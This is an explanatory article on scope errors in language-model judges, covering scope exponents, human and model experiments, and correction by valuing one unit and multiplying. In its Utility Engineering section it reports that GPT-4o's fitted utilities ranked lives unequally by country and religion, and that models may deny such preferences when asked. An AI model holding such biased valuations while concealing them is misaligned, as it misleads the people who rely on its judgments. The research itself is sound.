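# Explicit calculation and decomposition as a correction for scope errors in language-model judges

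## What scope errors are and how they appear in model judges

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares outcomes, actions or answers. Developers use model judges to grade the replies of other models, and researchers use them to rate large bodies of text. The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) describes its appeal as a scalable alternative to human annotation, and lists biases that earlier work had found towards answers in certain positions, longer answers, and answers the judge wrote itself.

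Model judges can also make errors about quantity. A judge rating how bad an outcome is may give nearly the same score whether the outcome affects a thousand people or a million. One proposed correction is to have the model value a single case, then use a calculation to account for the number of cases and, where it matters, their probability.

A scope error is a response to quantity that differs from the response idealized judgment would give, where idealized judgment is the verdict people would reach with full information, clear reasoning and time to reflect. A score that stays flat as the quantity changes is therefore a mistake only if idealized judgment would change with it. Value is not always proportional to quantity, though popular accounts of "scope neglect" often treat any departure from proportionality as an error. The tenth blanket does less for a cold person than the first, so a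 judge that valued ten blankets at ten times the value of one would commit a scope error by responding too strongly to quantity. The case for proportionality is far stronger for lives, since the thousandth person loses as much as the first.

Nobody can observe idealized judgment directly, so researchers look for weaker signs of error, such as answers that contradict each other or change with irrelevant features of the question.

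### The scope exponent and the bird study

A simple formula describes how strongly a judge responds to quantity:

V(n) = c·n^ρ

Here n is the number of cases, V(n) is the value the judge assigns to all of them together, and c is the value of one case. The power ρ (rho) is the scope exponent. At ρ = 1 value is proportional to quantity, and at ρ = 0 the judge ignores quantity altogether. At ρ = 0.5 a hundredfold increase in number multiplies value by ten. Two judgments are enough for a rough estimate:

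ρ = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(n₂/n₁)

The best-known human example comes from the aftermath of the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked people at two shopping malls how much they would pay to prevent migratory waterfowl from dying in uncovered waste-oil ponds. One group read that the measure would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88. Comparing the means for 2,000 and 200,000 birds gives ρ = ln(88/80) / ln(100), or about 0.02. The median answer was $25 in every group, which gives ρ = 0.

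These means are noisy. Each group had fewer than 300 usable answers, with standard deviations between $132 and $187, and most of the study's statistical tests found no significant difference between the groups. But the noise is too small to account for the lack of anything close to proportionality. A rough 95 percent interval, computed from the published standard deviations, allows the largest group's mean to exceed the smallest's by about $37 at most, and even a difference that large would put ρ near 0.08.

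The meaning of the flat response is less clear. Exxon paid for the research and stood to gain if courts distrusted such surveys. In the 2010 reprint of Desvousges and colleagues, Kevin Boyle, one of the team, writes that they chose their questions without pressure or guidance from the company. However, Desvousges recalls in his own preface that Exxon had circulated a list of research ideas and that the team's proposal took up several of them. He adds that he had expected the survey to pass "such a simple test".

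The respondents may also have made no mistake. Desvousges, Gable and colleagues (1993) pointed out in *Contingent valuation* that even the largest figure was under 2 percent of the total bird population. Someone who cares about the survival of the flocks, but not much about individual birds, could reasonably see little difference between the three versions. This explanation fits the team's companion survey less well. That survey asked about response centres for either small oil spills or spills of every size, and people offered no more for the broader protection. The 1993 article suggests that outrage over spills drives such answers, whatever the size of the spill.

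### Why a response goes flat

Some flat responses come from the rating scale. If a judge gives 7 out of 10 to a disease that kills a thousand people, it can give at most 10 to a disease that kills a million. This caps the measured exponent at about 0.05, regardless of how the model would have answered without the limit. Model judges also tend to leave much of the scale unused. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores for answers rated in isolation bunched near the top of both 1–5 and 1–10 scales and produced frequent ties. On the 1–5 scale, Llama 70B gave a strictly higher score to the answer that GPT-4 preferred in only 50.1 percent of cases, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9 percent. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested several features of rating scales and found that toxicity scores were the most sensitive, particularly to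 whether the scale included negative numbers. Neither paper varied the number of victims, but the constraint applies to any judge that has to fit a large range of quantities onto a short scale.

Compressed scores of this kind do harm mainly when a user multiplies or averages them as if they were on a ratio scale, meaning one with a true zero, where "twice as much" has a meaning. A judge could, without error, use a 0–10 scale on which each step stands for a tenfold increase, as seismologists do with magnitudes.

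A judge may also respond to a typical instance of the outcome. Someone who reads about the ponds pictures one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, whether 2,000 birds are affected or 200,000. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade explained insensitivity to scope this way in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999). They argued that dollar answers to such questions express an attitude toward the issue and are weak evidence of economic preferences. (The greater sympathy that people often feel for one identified victim than for a large group may be a related effect.) People can also be insensitive to scope in forecasting, where values do not enter into the answer. In early 2012 Barbara Mellers and colleagues asked one group of forecasters how likely the Assad regime was to fall within three months and another group how likely it was within six. Ordinary forecasters answered 40 percent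 and 41 percent. The similarity of those answers has to come from how people handle quantities. A language model trained on what people write could plausibly pick up the same habit, though this is a conjecture about the cause of scope errors in model judges.

The remaining possibility is that the judge has considered the matter and believes that additional units add little value. A library that owns one copy of a dictionary gains almost nothing from a fortieth. Even for lives, the usual axioms of expected-utility theory require only that utility increase with the number saved. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) notes that this function can be as concave as one likes. A judge that holds such a view after full reflection commits no scope error, however low its exponent.

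A judge's scores may stay flat as the quantity changes because of the rating scale, because the model judges by a typical instance, or because of a considered view that quantity doesn't matter. The flat scores alone don't show which cause is responsible, but changing the question can help separate them. If the flatness disappears when the judge can answer with any positive number, the scale was probably responsible. If it disappears when the judge sees several quantities at once, judging by a typical instance is the more likely cause. If it reflects a considered view, it should persist through both changes.

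### When compression changes a decision

A judge whose exponent is too low but still positive ranks quantities correctly, because n^ρ rises with n for every positive ρ. If options differ only in how many people they help, and helping more people is better, this judge picks the same option as idealized judgment would. A developer who only needs to know which of two such programmes is better doesn't need to correct the compression.

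Even this use has a practical limit. At ρ = 0.02, going from a thousand people to a million raises the value by 15 percent, and a judge's ordinary inconsistency can hide a difference of that size. When *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* sampled each rating ten times, at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent score. Rounding to whole numbers also turns small differences into ties.

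Comparing a judge's rankings with human rankings will not reveal the compression either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, compared model judges with human markers on 977 essays from the Brazilian school-leaving examination, scored from 0 to 1,000. The judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth. Noise in the human marks alone would produce some of this gap. Still, correlation and agreement statistics did not show how far the judges' scores were from the human scale.

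Scope errors do harm when a judge must weigh the number of people helped against something else, such as severity or probability. Suppose a judge values one cure of a severe condition at ten times one cure of a mild condition and multiplies correctly by probability. Its only peculiarity is the exponent it applies to the number of cures. The table shows the trade-offs that follow from the formula.

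| Scope exponent ρ | Value of 1,000,000 cases relative to 1,000 | Mild cases needed to match one severe case, as a multiple of the number of severe cases | Chance of helping 1,000,000 that equals helping 1,000 for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 100 | 3.2% |
| 0.2 | 4 times | 100,000 | 25% |
| 0.02 | 1.15 times | 10^50 | 87% |

With ρ = 0.2, the judge prefers curing 1,000 severe cases to curing 1,000,000 mild ones, even though curing the mild cases would be worth 100 times as much if value were proportional to number. The judge would also choose to help a thousand people for certain over a 20 percent chance of helping a million. At 0.02, the exponent from the bird study, comparisons depend almost entirely on severity and probability.

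The table also applies to judges that are too sensitive to scope. If idealized judgment had an exponent of 0.5 in some domain, a proportional judge would accept a 1 percent chance of the larger benefit when idealized judgment would require more than 3 percent.

### Rating outcomes alone and side by side

The most detailed measurements of scope exponents in language models come from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, October 2026). Marks and Vollberg asked ten models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums of money. Nine had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and one was a base model. The sums were twenty different gains and twenty losses, ranging from £0.20 to £12, and the models answered on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). For each post-trained model, they simulated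 30 participants, each an independent series of calls to that model, and fitted power functions of the kind given above, with separate values of c and ρ for gains and losses.

When each outcome had its own prompt, the nine post-trained models had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. The largest sum was 60 times the smallest, so an exponent of 0.37 means that the strongest feeling was about four and a half times the weakest, and an exponent of 0.01 means that the two were almost equal. The flattest model was gpt-4o-mini, at 0.03 or below for both gains and losses. Gemini-3-flash rated gains of £2 or less at about three quarters of the maximum on average and gains of £6 or more at the maximum, so its ratings could not rise further for larger gains. The usual human estimate is about 0.88, but it comes from choices between gambles, not ratings of feeling, so the comparison is loose. The base model's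 exponent was about 0.07, which is evidence against the idea that post-training alone flattens the response, though the figure comes from an earlier run with slightly different prompts and Marks and Vollberg treat it as preliminary.

Two models, kimi-k2.5 and gpt-5-nano, also rated the sums under joint evaluation, with all forty outcomes in one prompt. An intermediate "memory" condition presented the outcomes one at a time but kept the model's earlier answers in view. A second experiment repeated all three conditions with percentage gains and losses on a stock.

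| How the model saw the outcomes | kimi-k2.5, gains / losses | gpt-5-nano, gains / losses | Stock version, range over both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.26–0.43 |
| One at a time, earlier answers in view | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.34 / 0.45 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All together (joint evaluation) | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

The scale stayed at −50 to +50 throughout, so its upper limit alone cannot explain the flat answers. The conditions differed in whether the model knew about the other outcomes that had to fit on the same scale. A model that sees only "you win £2" cannot know that £12 is coming. People show a similar shift, and Boyle raised the same point about the bird study, noting that each respondent saw one number, whereas buyers in a market see the alternatives.

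The models' choices support the same conclusion. Offered a gamble or a sure sum, five of the nine post-trained models took the gamble on at least 94 percent of the trials where it had the higher expected value, and on no more than 10 percent of those where it had the lower. One of the five was gpt-5-nano, which had exponents near 0.17 when it rated outcomes one at a time. Evidently the model can use the size of the sums, but direct scoring, where the judge rates the whole outcome in one step, makes poor use of that ability. However, a choice always puts two outcomes side by side, so this is not independent evidence that the model has a second, better set of values.

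The joint figures call for some caution because joint evaluation changes the format as well as the context. The model returns a single list, which may encourage it to spread its numbers out. The memory condition controls for this by keeping one answer per prompt. Its exponents also rise, but the simulated participants varied widely, with responses ranging from nearly straight lines to near-steps. Quality checks flagged more than a negligible number of trials only for gpt-5-nano under joint evaluation, where one check looked for ratings that repeat the stated sum. Marks and Vollberg report that removing the flagged trials did not change their qualitative conclusions.

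The larger limits concern how far the experiment applies to judgments of serious outcomes. It used small sums of money and first-person feelings, and only two models went through every condition. The sums varied sixtyfold, while going from a thousand people to a million is a thousandfold increase. The joint exponent of 0.98 is also not necessarily the right one. A person who wins £12 probably does not feel 60 times as happy as a person who wins 20p, so for this question a moderately curved response may be closer to idealized judgment. The experiment does establish that the exponent depends heavily on presentation. Under idealized judgment, it would not change from 0.17 to 0.98 because the prompt was laid out differently, so at least one of the two figures must be a scope error.

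### Scope tests without a correct answer

Environmental economists have long needed ways to find errors where nobody knows the true value. One of their tools, the scope test, checks whether people value a larger good at least as much as a smaller good it contains. The test is useful here because it doesn't depend on a particular exponent. A judge that assigns a lower value to strictly more of something good has made a scope error on almost any account of idealized judgment.

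Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, ran such tests on six models, using a published survey on water quality in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for a policy that would raise its taxes for five years. The adviser role matters because a survey respondent who fails a scope test may just have cognitive limits, whereas an adviser who recommends paying less for a larger improvement has given bad advice.

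Some policies contained others by design. For example, raising all waters to at least Level 2 on the survey's quality scale, where lower numbers mean cleaner water, also raises them to at least Level 3. Each policy covered the household's own watershed, another watershed of equal size, or the whole study region, which is about 25 times larger and includes the home watershed. Alexander and Kling tested every policy at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 a year and at three household incomes, with ten runs each, for 16,200 votes in all. They defined a model's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes.

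At an income of $75,000, two models voted yes too often for their values to be compared. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 first-round runs, including those at $3,000 a year, and GPT-4o mini voted yes 87 percent of the time at that price. On the nested-scope test, which compared Level 2 with Level 3, the six models produced one violation, by Haiku at the lowest income, and it was within the noise. Violations were more common on the spatial-extent test, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region less than the home watershed inside it in five of eight scored comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison that could be scored. In a second analysis with fitted demand curves, only one of the failures was statistically significant. In that case, Sonnet 4.5, at an income of $35,000, valued the region at $919 and the home watershed at $1,620.

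A small increase in value is enough to pass the test. For an improvement of one level at an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's fitted value rises from $1,155 for the home watershed to $1,463 for the region, and Terra's rises from $1,623 to $2,066. Since the region is 25 times larger, both increases correspond to a scope exponent of about 0.07. The human averages in the original survey do not rise ($316 and $300). Such low exponents may be sensible for a household, which has a limited budget and cares most about the water near home. Sonnet 5 values the same improvement in a distant watershed of equal size at only $462. The test can detect a response in the wrong direction, but it doesn't show how large a response in the right direction should be.

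In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models to name the highest tax worth paying. Letting the model reason before it gave a figure, instead of demanding a bare dollar amount, multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. In the formula, multiplying every answer by the same factor raises c and leaves ρ unchanged. The reported factors therefore show that written reasoning greatly changes the size of a valuation, but not that it makes the valuation more sensitive to quantity. Haiku's answers also conflicted across formats. Its median maximum never exceeded $1,650, yet in the vote it accepted $3,000 every time, at a lower household income.

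Alexander and Kling state that these tests establish coherence, not correctness. Their highest tax was $3,000, so many comparisons passed by default, and they ran each tax level ten times, which leaves individual results noisy. At an income of $75,000, the two newest models' values averaged about four and six times the human ones, and the scope tests don't show whether the models' values or the human values are closer to the truth. A model's training data may have included the literature on scope tests, so the model may have learned which answers pass. It could even pass by taking a fixed share of the household's income and discounting it for distance, without taking the improvement in the water into account.

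## Valuing one unit and multiplying by the quantity

The most direct way to correct a weak response to quantity is to keep quantity out of the judgment and bring it in afterwards by calculation. The judged value of one case is the unit value, and the result of the calculation is the computed total. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a unit for each outcome, such as one person cured.
2. Ask the judge for the value of that unit on a ratio scale, so that 20 means twice as much as 10.
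3. Take the quantity from the description of the outcome.
4. Multiply the unit value by the quantity.
5. Compare the totals.

Suppose a judge has to compare two health programmes. One lets 1,000 people keep their sight for 30 years, and the other spares 5 million people a two-day fever. The judge can measure the value of each in years of full health. In this example, a year of blindness counts as a loss of 0.19 healthy years, and a year of fever as a loss of 0.05. These weights are assumed for the example, but they are close to those that the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that measures the toll of illness, has used for blindness and for a moderate infection.

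Sight: 1,000 × 30 × 0.19 = 5,700 healthy years

Fever: 5,000,000 × (2/365) × 0.05 ≈ 1,370 healthy years

The sight programme does about four times as much good as the fever programme. Keeping one person's sight is worth 5.7 healthy years, and sparing one person the fever is worth a tenth of a day. One case of blindness is therefore as bad as about 20,800 fevers, and the fever programme would have to reach more than about 20.8 million people to do more good than the sight programme. This calculation adds benefits linearly across people. Whether any number of fevers should outweigh blindness is a separate question.

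The multiplication is easy, but its inputs are hard to get right. The unit value has to be an average over all cases, but a judge asked about "a two-day fever" will probably value a typical one, which leaves out rare deaths. If one fever in 10,000 were fatal and each death meant 40 lost years of life, the 5 million fevers would include 500 deaths and 20,000 lost years, more than three times the total for sight.

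The calculation also multiplies by duration, counting the thirtieth year of sight as much as the first. Someone who discounts future years at 3 percent would count the 30 years as about 20, which lowers the sight total to roughly 3,800 and the crossover to about 14 million people. The number of people also needs care, because a programme that treats 5 million people prevents fewer than 5 million fevers if some of them would have stayed well anyway.

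### Why a 1-to-10 rating cannot be multiplied

A developer who already has a judge that rates outcomes from 1 to 10 might try to use those ratings as unit values. Say the judge gives 9 to saving one person's sight and 2 to sparing one person a fever. Multiplying by the number of people, 1,000 and 5 million, gives 9,000 for sight and 10 million for fever, so the fever programme scores more than a thousand times higher. Better ratings would not fix this, because two ratings between 1 and 10 can differ by at most a factor of ten, while the weights above make saving one person's sight worth preventing about 20,800 fevers. Even the ratings most favourable to sight, 10 and 1, give 10,000 against 5 million.

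A longer scale would ease that problem, but ratings also lack a meaningful zero. If a judge rates two outcomes 8 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, the first seems four times as good. If the same scale were labeled from 0 to 9, the ratings would be 7 and 1, and the first would seem seven times as good. The judgment is the same, but multiplying the ratings by quantities makes the totals depend on the scale's arbitrary starting point.

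Letting the judge answer with any positive number removes the ceiling, if the question defines what the numbers mean. The question can do this with a reference case: "If sparing one person a two-day fever counts as 1, what number should saving one person's sight for 30 years get?" The judge may still treat this as an informal rating and answer 100 because 100 sounds like a lot. Adding a third outcome for comparison helps catch this. If the judge values saving one person's sight 200 times as much as preventing a broken arm, and preventing a broken arm 100 times as much as preventing a fever, it should value saving one person's sight 20,000 times as much as preventing a fever. If it answers 500 when asked directly, at least one of its answers is not a usable ratio.

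### Trade-off questions in health economics

Another way to get a ratio is to ask how many of one outcome would be as good as one of another. The answer is a count of people, so it has a true zero and "twice as many" is meaningful. If preventing 20,000 fevers is as good as saving one person's sight, then preventing one fever is worth 1/20,000 as much.

Health economists call this a person trade-off. In the mid-1990s the Global Burden of Disease study used it to set disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. One of its questions compared giving 1,000 healthy people an extra year of life with restoring N people to full health for a year, where all N had some condition such as blindness. The respondent chose the N that made the two equally good. The benefits then match when

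1,000 × 1 = N × D

where D is the disability weight, so D = 1,000/N. An answer of 20,000 gives a weight of 0.05, and an answer of about 5,260 gives 0.19. Multiplying the weight by the number of people and the years they spend with the condition gives the healthy years lost to it, which is the calculation in the sight-and-fever example.

The study paired this with a second question, which compared an extra year of life for 1,000 healthy people with an extra year for N people who have the condition and keep it. The weight is then 1 − 1,000/N. A respondent who answered 5,260 to the first question has to answer about 1,235 to the second for the weights to agree, and the study's panels had to revise answers that clashed. Many people object to the second question because an answer above 1,000 counts a disabled person's life for less. Someone who refuses to do so answers 1,000, which implies a weight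 of zero, even if they think that curing blindness is very valuable. Because the two questions involve different choices, a reasonable person can give answers that do not fit a single weight. For a model judge, the safest trade-off question is therefore one that resembles the decision the computed total will inform.

Changing the question can change the unit value greatly. The study's 2010 edition mainly asked people which of two described individuals was healthier, and the weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2. With the older weight, the sight programme would be worth about 18,000 healthy years, and the fever programme would need about 66 million people to match it.

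Trade-off questions also work where no established measure of value exists. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, surveyed 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries about the trade-off between poverty and early death. Both the median and the mean answer implied that people would spend no more than about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life, so they considered a year in poverty at least about half as bad as losing a year of life. A policy analyst could use that ratio to combine poverty and mortality in one total.

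There is a catch for judges with scope errors. A person trade-off asks the judge to weigh a number of people, which is the task it does badly. Suppose the judge values one case of X at r times one case of Y, but responds to numbers as n^ρ. It will call N cases of Y as good as one case of X when N^ρ = r, so it answers

N = r^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, a judge that rates X as 100 times as good as Y will output 10,000. At ρ = 0.2, it will output 10 billion. Using these outputs as unit values brings the scope error back into the calculation and makes it worse for the milder outcome.

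Asking "how many times as good is one case of X as one case of Y?" avoids the problem because it compares one person with one person. The answer can still be wrong if the judge tends not to give large numbers. Asking both this and the trade-off question is a useful check. If the direct ratio is 100 and the trade-off answer is 10,000, the implied exponent is ln(100)/ln(10,000), or 0.5. A gap this large shows that the judge's answers are inconsistent under multiplication, but not which answer is closer to idealized judgment.

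### Exchange rates from pairwise choices

A judge that is poor at naming numbers may still be able to choose between two options. A researcher can then infer the exchange rate by varying the quantities and noting where the choice flips. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave language models pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives in two countries, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because some models always pick the same letter when they are nearly indifferent.

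The choices were not perfectly consistent, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for noise. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fitted means give each outcome a position on a common scale. For each kind of good X, the team then fitted a curve to the means for different quantities N:

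U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X

The analysis excluded any good whose fitted curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. Setting two curves equal shows how much of one good matches a given amount of another. When the slopes are equal, the exchange rate is exp((b_X − b_Y)/a) units of Y per unit of X at every quantity. When they differ, the rate changes with the quantity, so a single figure can only summarise it.

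For GPT-4o, the method estimated that roughly ten lives in the United States had the same value as one life in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives the same value as one atheist life. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

These numbers illustrate the difference between an exchange rate and a unit value. The fitted utilities can't meaningfully be multiplied by a quantity, since they have no true zero and ln(N) falls without limit as N approaches zero. The exchange rates seem more suitable because they are ratios between quantities, but they have the same weakness as the person trade-off. If the value the model assigns grows as the number of lives to the power 0.2, a rate of ten to one can arise when it values a single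 Japanese life at only about 1.6 times a single American one, because 1.6 to the fifth power is about ten. Any such gap would still be troubling, but much smaller than the ten-to-one rate suggests.

The logarithmic curve does not determine the exponent either. On such a curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from a million to 10 million. This could reflect severe compression, but the statistical model measures utility against the noise in the choices, so a judge that valued lives in exact proportion to their number, but misjudged each total by some random percentage, would produce the same curve. Gambles could help distinguish the two explanations, because the shape of the curve then affects which bet the language model takes. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities for gambles come closer to the expected utilities of the possible results, which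 is some evidence that the fitted utilities reflect more than noise. The examples they describe involve money and elections, so this is weak support for the curves fitted to lives.

A more basic objection is that the prompt introduces the options as observations about the state of the world, so a model may read them as two pieces of news and pick the better news. Someone who learns that 100 people in Norway have escaped death by famine also learns that Norway has a famine. They could prefer the same report from a country already known to be in famine without valuing Norwegians any less. The options also don't specify that choosing one group means the other goes without help.

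In an online exchange about the paper, its lead author replied that terminal illness, the subject of the country comparison, occurs everywhere, so hearing of some cases reveals little about a country. He added that the results changed little when the prompt stated that the people would otherwise die. A critic who reran the experiment reported that the gaps between countries shrank substantially when the prompt made explicit that only one of the two outcomes could happen. The lead author also said that letting the models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to one. These reruns are weaker evidence than published results, but together they suggest that the ten-to-one figure depends on how the team asked the question.

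Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or rephrased the request. These checks do not settle the matter, because they describe no rephrasing in which the model is told that its answer decides who lives. A developer who wants unit values for a judge can avoid the ambiguity by describing two actions, saying that exactly one will happen, and stating what becomes of the people in the other group.

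### How the choice of unit changes the total

The first step of the procedure is choosing the unit, and a judge with a scope error reaches different totals depending on that choice. The total for a million people should be the same whether the unit is one person or a group of a thousand.

Suppose the judge's value for n cases is c·n^ρ, and the unit is a block of u cases. The judge values one block at c·u^ρ. There are n/u blocks, so the computed total is

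(n/u) · c·u^ρ = c·n·u^(ρ−1)

If ρ = 1, the last factor equals 1 and block size doesn't affect the total. If ρ is below 1, larger blocks give smaller totals. At ρ = 0.2, using blocks of 1,000 people instead of one person divides the total by 1,000^0.8, or about 250. The table gives the computed total for a million people, with the value of one case set to 1.

| Block the judge values | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.2 |
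|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 people | 1,000,000 | 794,000 | 316,000 | 158,000 |
| 1,000 people | 1,000,000 | 501,000 | 31,600 | 3,980 |
| 1,000,000 people | 1,000,000 | 251,000 | 1,000 | 16 |

In the bottom row, the block is the whole outcome, so there is nothing to multiply and the procedure is the same as direct scoring. Valuing one person and scoring the whole outcome are the two ends of a range, and every block size in between partly corrects the scope error.

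In the bird study, people offered a mean of $80 for the smallest group, 2,000 birds. Using that group as the unit and multiplying by 100 gives a value of $8,000 for 200,000 birds, about 90 times what people offered for that number directly.

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. In the sight and fever example, let ρ = 0.2 for both programmes and keep the same values for single cases. If the judge values the 1,000 sight cases as one block and the fevers one at a time, the sight total drops from 5,700 to about 23 while the fever total stays at 1,370. Using blocks of 1,000 for both programmes restores the original order because both totals shrink by the same factor. But equal blocks guarantee the original order only if the two exponents are equal. With ρ = 0.2 for sight and 0.5 for fevers, blocks of 1,000 give about 23 for sight and 43 for fevers, so the fever programme ranks higher.

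The same applies to duration. If a judge's response to years has an exponent of 0.5, valuing one year of sight and multiplying by 30 gives a total about five and a half times as large as valuing the 30 years together.

This dependence makes a good test of a judge because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. The tester asks for the value of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 cases on the same ratio scale, scales each answer up to the full quantity, and compares the totals. Plotting the logarithm of the total against the logarithm of the block size gives a line with slope ρ − 1. A flat line means the judge's values are consistent with multiplication over the range tested. Repeating each question several times shows how much of any slope is noise.

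Each block size needs its own prompt, because joint evaluation can raise a judge's exponent sharply, as it did in Marks and Vollberg's experiment. A judge given 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 cases in one list may keep its answers in proportion and so pass a test that it would fail in ordinary use.

The line may slope because the judge neglects quantity, in which case the value for a single person is the better starting point. It may also slope because further cases really are worth less, as a tenth blanket is worth less than the first, in which case the judge is right and multiplying is wrong. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. When the cases are separate lives, the first is more plausible and one person is the natural unit. Birds, wetlands and languages have no obvious unit. A conservationist might count individual birds or whole populations, and if the judge's ρ is far from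 1, this choice could affect the total more than the judge's valuation of birds does.

### Unit asking: what people do with a unit value

*Unit Asking* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) tested a related idea on people. Fund-raisers first asked donors how much they would hypothetically give to help one needy person, and then how much they would give to help the whole group. The first question is meant to make donors notice that the group contains many people.

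The first experiment concerned Christmas presents for 20 children from low-income families. It had 180 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause*. Those asked only about the 20 children offered about $18 on average, while those who first considered one child offered about $49 for all 20. Another group, asked only about a single child, offered about $15, according to Simmons (2013) in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*. Going from $15 for one child to $18 for 20 implies a scope exponent of about 0.06, and going from $15 to $49 implies about 0.4. Multiplying $15 by 20 would have given $300.

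Two real fund-raisers followed. In one, 320 employees of a Chinese company gave money to 40 students in rural Sichuan. In the other, 101 wealthy business students supported the research of 70 doctoral students. Unit asking increased donations in both, but reports differ on how much. *Unit Asking*, a replication with the same main title by Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020), gives ratios of 1.65 and 4.44 between the unit-asking and control groups. The Association for Psychological Science reports increases of about 90 percent and over 500 percent, which would be ratios of about 1.9 and more than 6.

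Replications have found the effect, though it is usually smaller. Simmons ran two replications, the first with his own materials and about 100 people per condition. The standardised difference between unit asking and control was 0.24, which was not significant at the 5 percent level. The second used the original materials and about 150 people per condition, and the difference was 0.48, compared with 0.88 in the original study. Karlsson and colleagues tested 1,039 people on appeals for 20 children, 20 koalas or 20 forest sites threatened by fire. The mean offer was $15.03 with unit asking and $8.25 without it. The first study in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) had 984 participants after exclusions, and the mean offer was $89.92 with unit asking and $47.09 without it.

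Most of these experiments, however, kept the group at one size, so they can show that people give more but not that they would give still more to a larger group. In terms of the formula, the method might raise c and leave ρ unchanged. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) tested this by varying the group's size in four donation studies with 2,045 participants. Unit asking gave donations a one-off boost, but they did not increase with the group's size. Asking about a series of growing groups raised donations further in three of the four studies, but they still did not increase with the group's size.

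Moche and colleagues read their results more favourably, as evidence that unit asking makes people more sensitive to the number in need. Their fifth study varied both the size of the unit (one child or five) and the size of the group (20 or 200), and the strength of the effect depended on both. Even if they are right, people's answers in these studies were far from what multiplying would give. When Karlsson and colleagues asked the unit question, 34 to 53 percent of people, depending on the cause, offered exactly as much for 20 units as for one.

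Some of those people may have had good reasons. A donor with $10 to spare can sensibly give $10 whether it helps one child or 20, because a donation also reflects what the donor can afford. This may be why a fifth study in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* had a different result. It used contingent valuation, the survey method of the bird study, instead of asking for donations, and its 537 participants' answers responded to scope whichever way the researchers asked.

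The context of the unit question also seems to matter. In later experiments where people played aid policymakers, the method raised their motivation to help when the single child belonged to the group they were about to judge. When the child and the group appeared as separate projects, the method had no effect or slightly lowered motivation.

A prompt that tells a model judge to think about one person before scoring the whole outcome is a form of unit asking, because it doesn't require the model to multiply. It might raise every score by a similar factor without changing the exponent that relates score to group size. A developer who tries such a prompt should test it on several group sizes, because a higher score for a single group wouldn't show whether the exponent had changed.

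## Working out expected value in the judge's written reasoning

A language model can do the multiplication itself if it writes out the steps before it answers. Asking it to do this is called chain-of-thought prompting. The model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything already written. Once it has written that 5 percent of 40,000 is 2,000, it can use that result in the next line. A judge that must answer immediately has no written results to use.

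Chain-of-thought prompting helps models with arithmetic and logic problems, which have right answers. It could also help with valuation, but a model can just as easily write several plausible paragraphs supporting a score that ignores quantity. Whether it helps therefore depends largely on the instructions in the prompt about what to write.

### The steps of the calculation

A written expected-value calculation goes as follows:

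1. List the possible outcomes of each option.
2. Give each outcome a probability, so that the probabilities for each option add up to 1.
3. Give each outcome a value, using the unit value and the number of people.
4. Multiply each value by its probability and add the products.
5. Choose the option with the larger total.

Suppose a judge compares two ways of protecting people from typhoid. Repairing old wells will protect 2,000 people for certain. A new filter has a 70 percent chance of failing completely, a 25 percent chance of protecting 6,000 people and a 5 percent chance of protecting 40,000. If protecting one person counts as 1, the totals are:

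Wells: 1 × 2,000 = 2,000

Filter: (0.70 × 0) + (0.25 × 6,000) + (0.05 × 40,000) = 3,500

The filter has the higher expected value. Without the calculation, a judge with a scope exponent of 0.2 that weighed probabilities correctly would value the wells at about 4.6 and the filter at about 1.8, so it would choose the wells.

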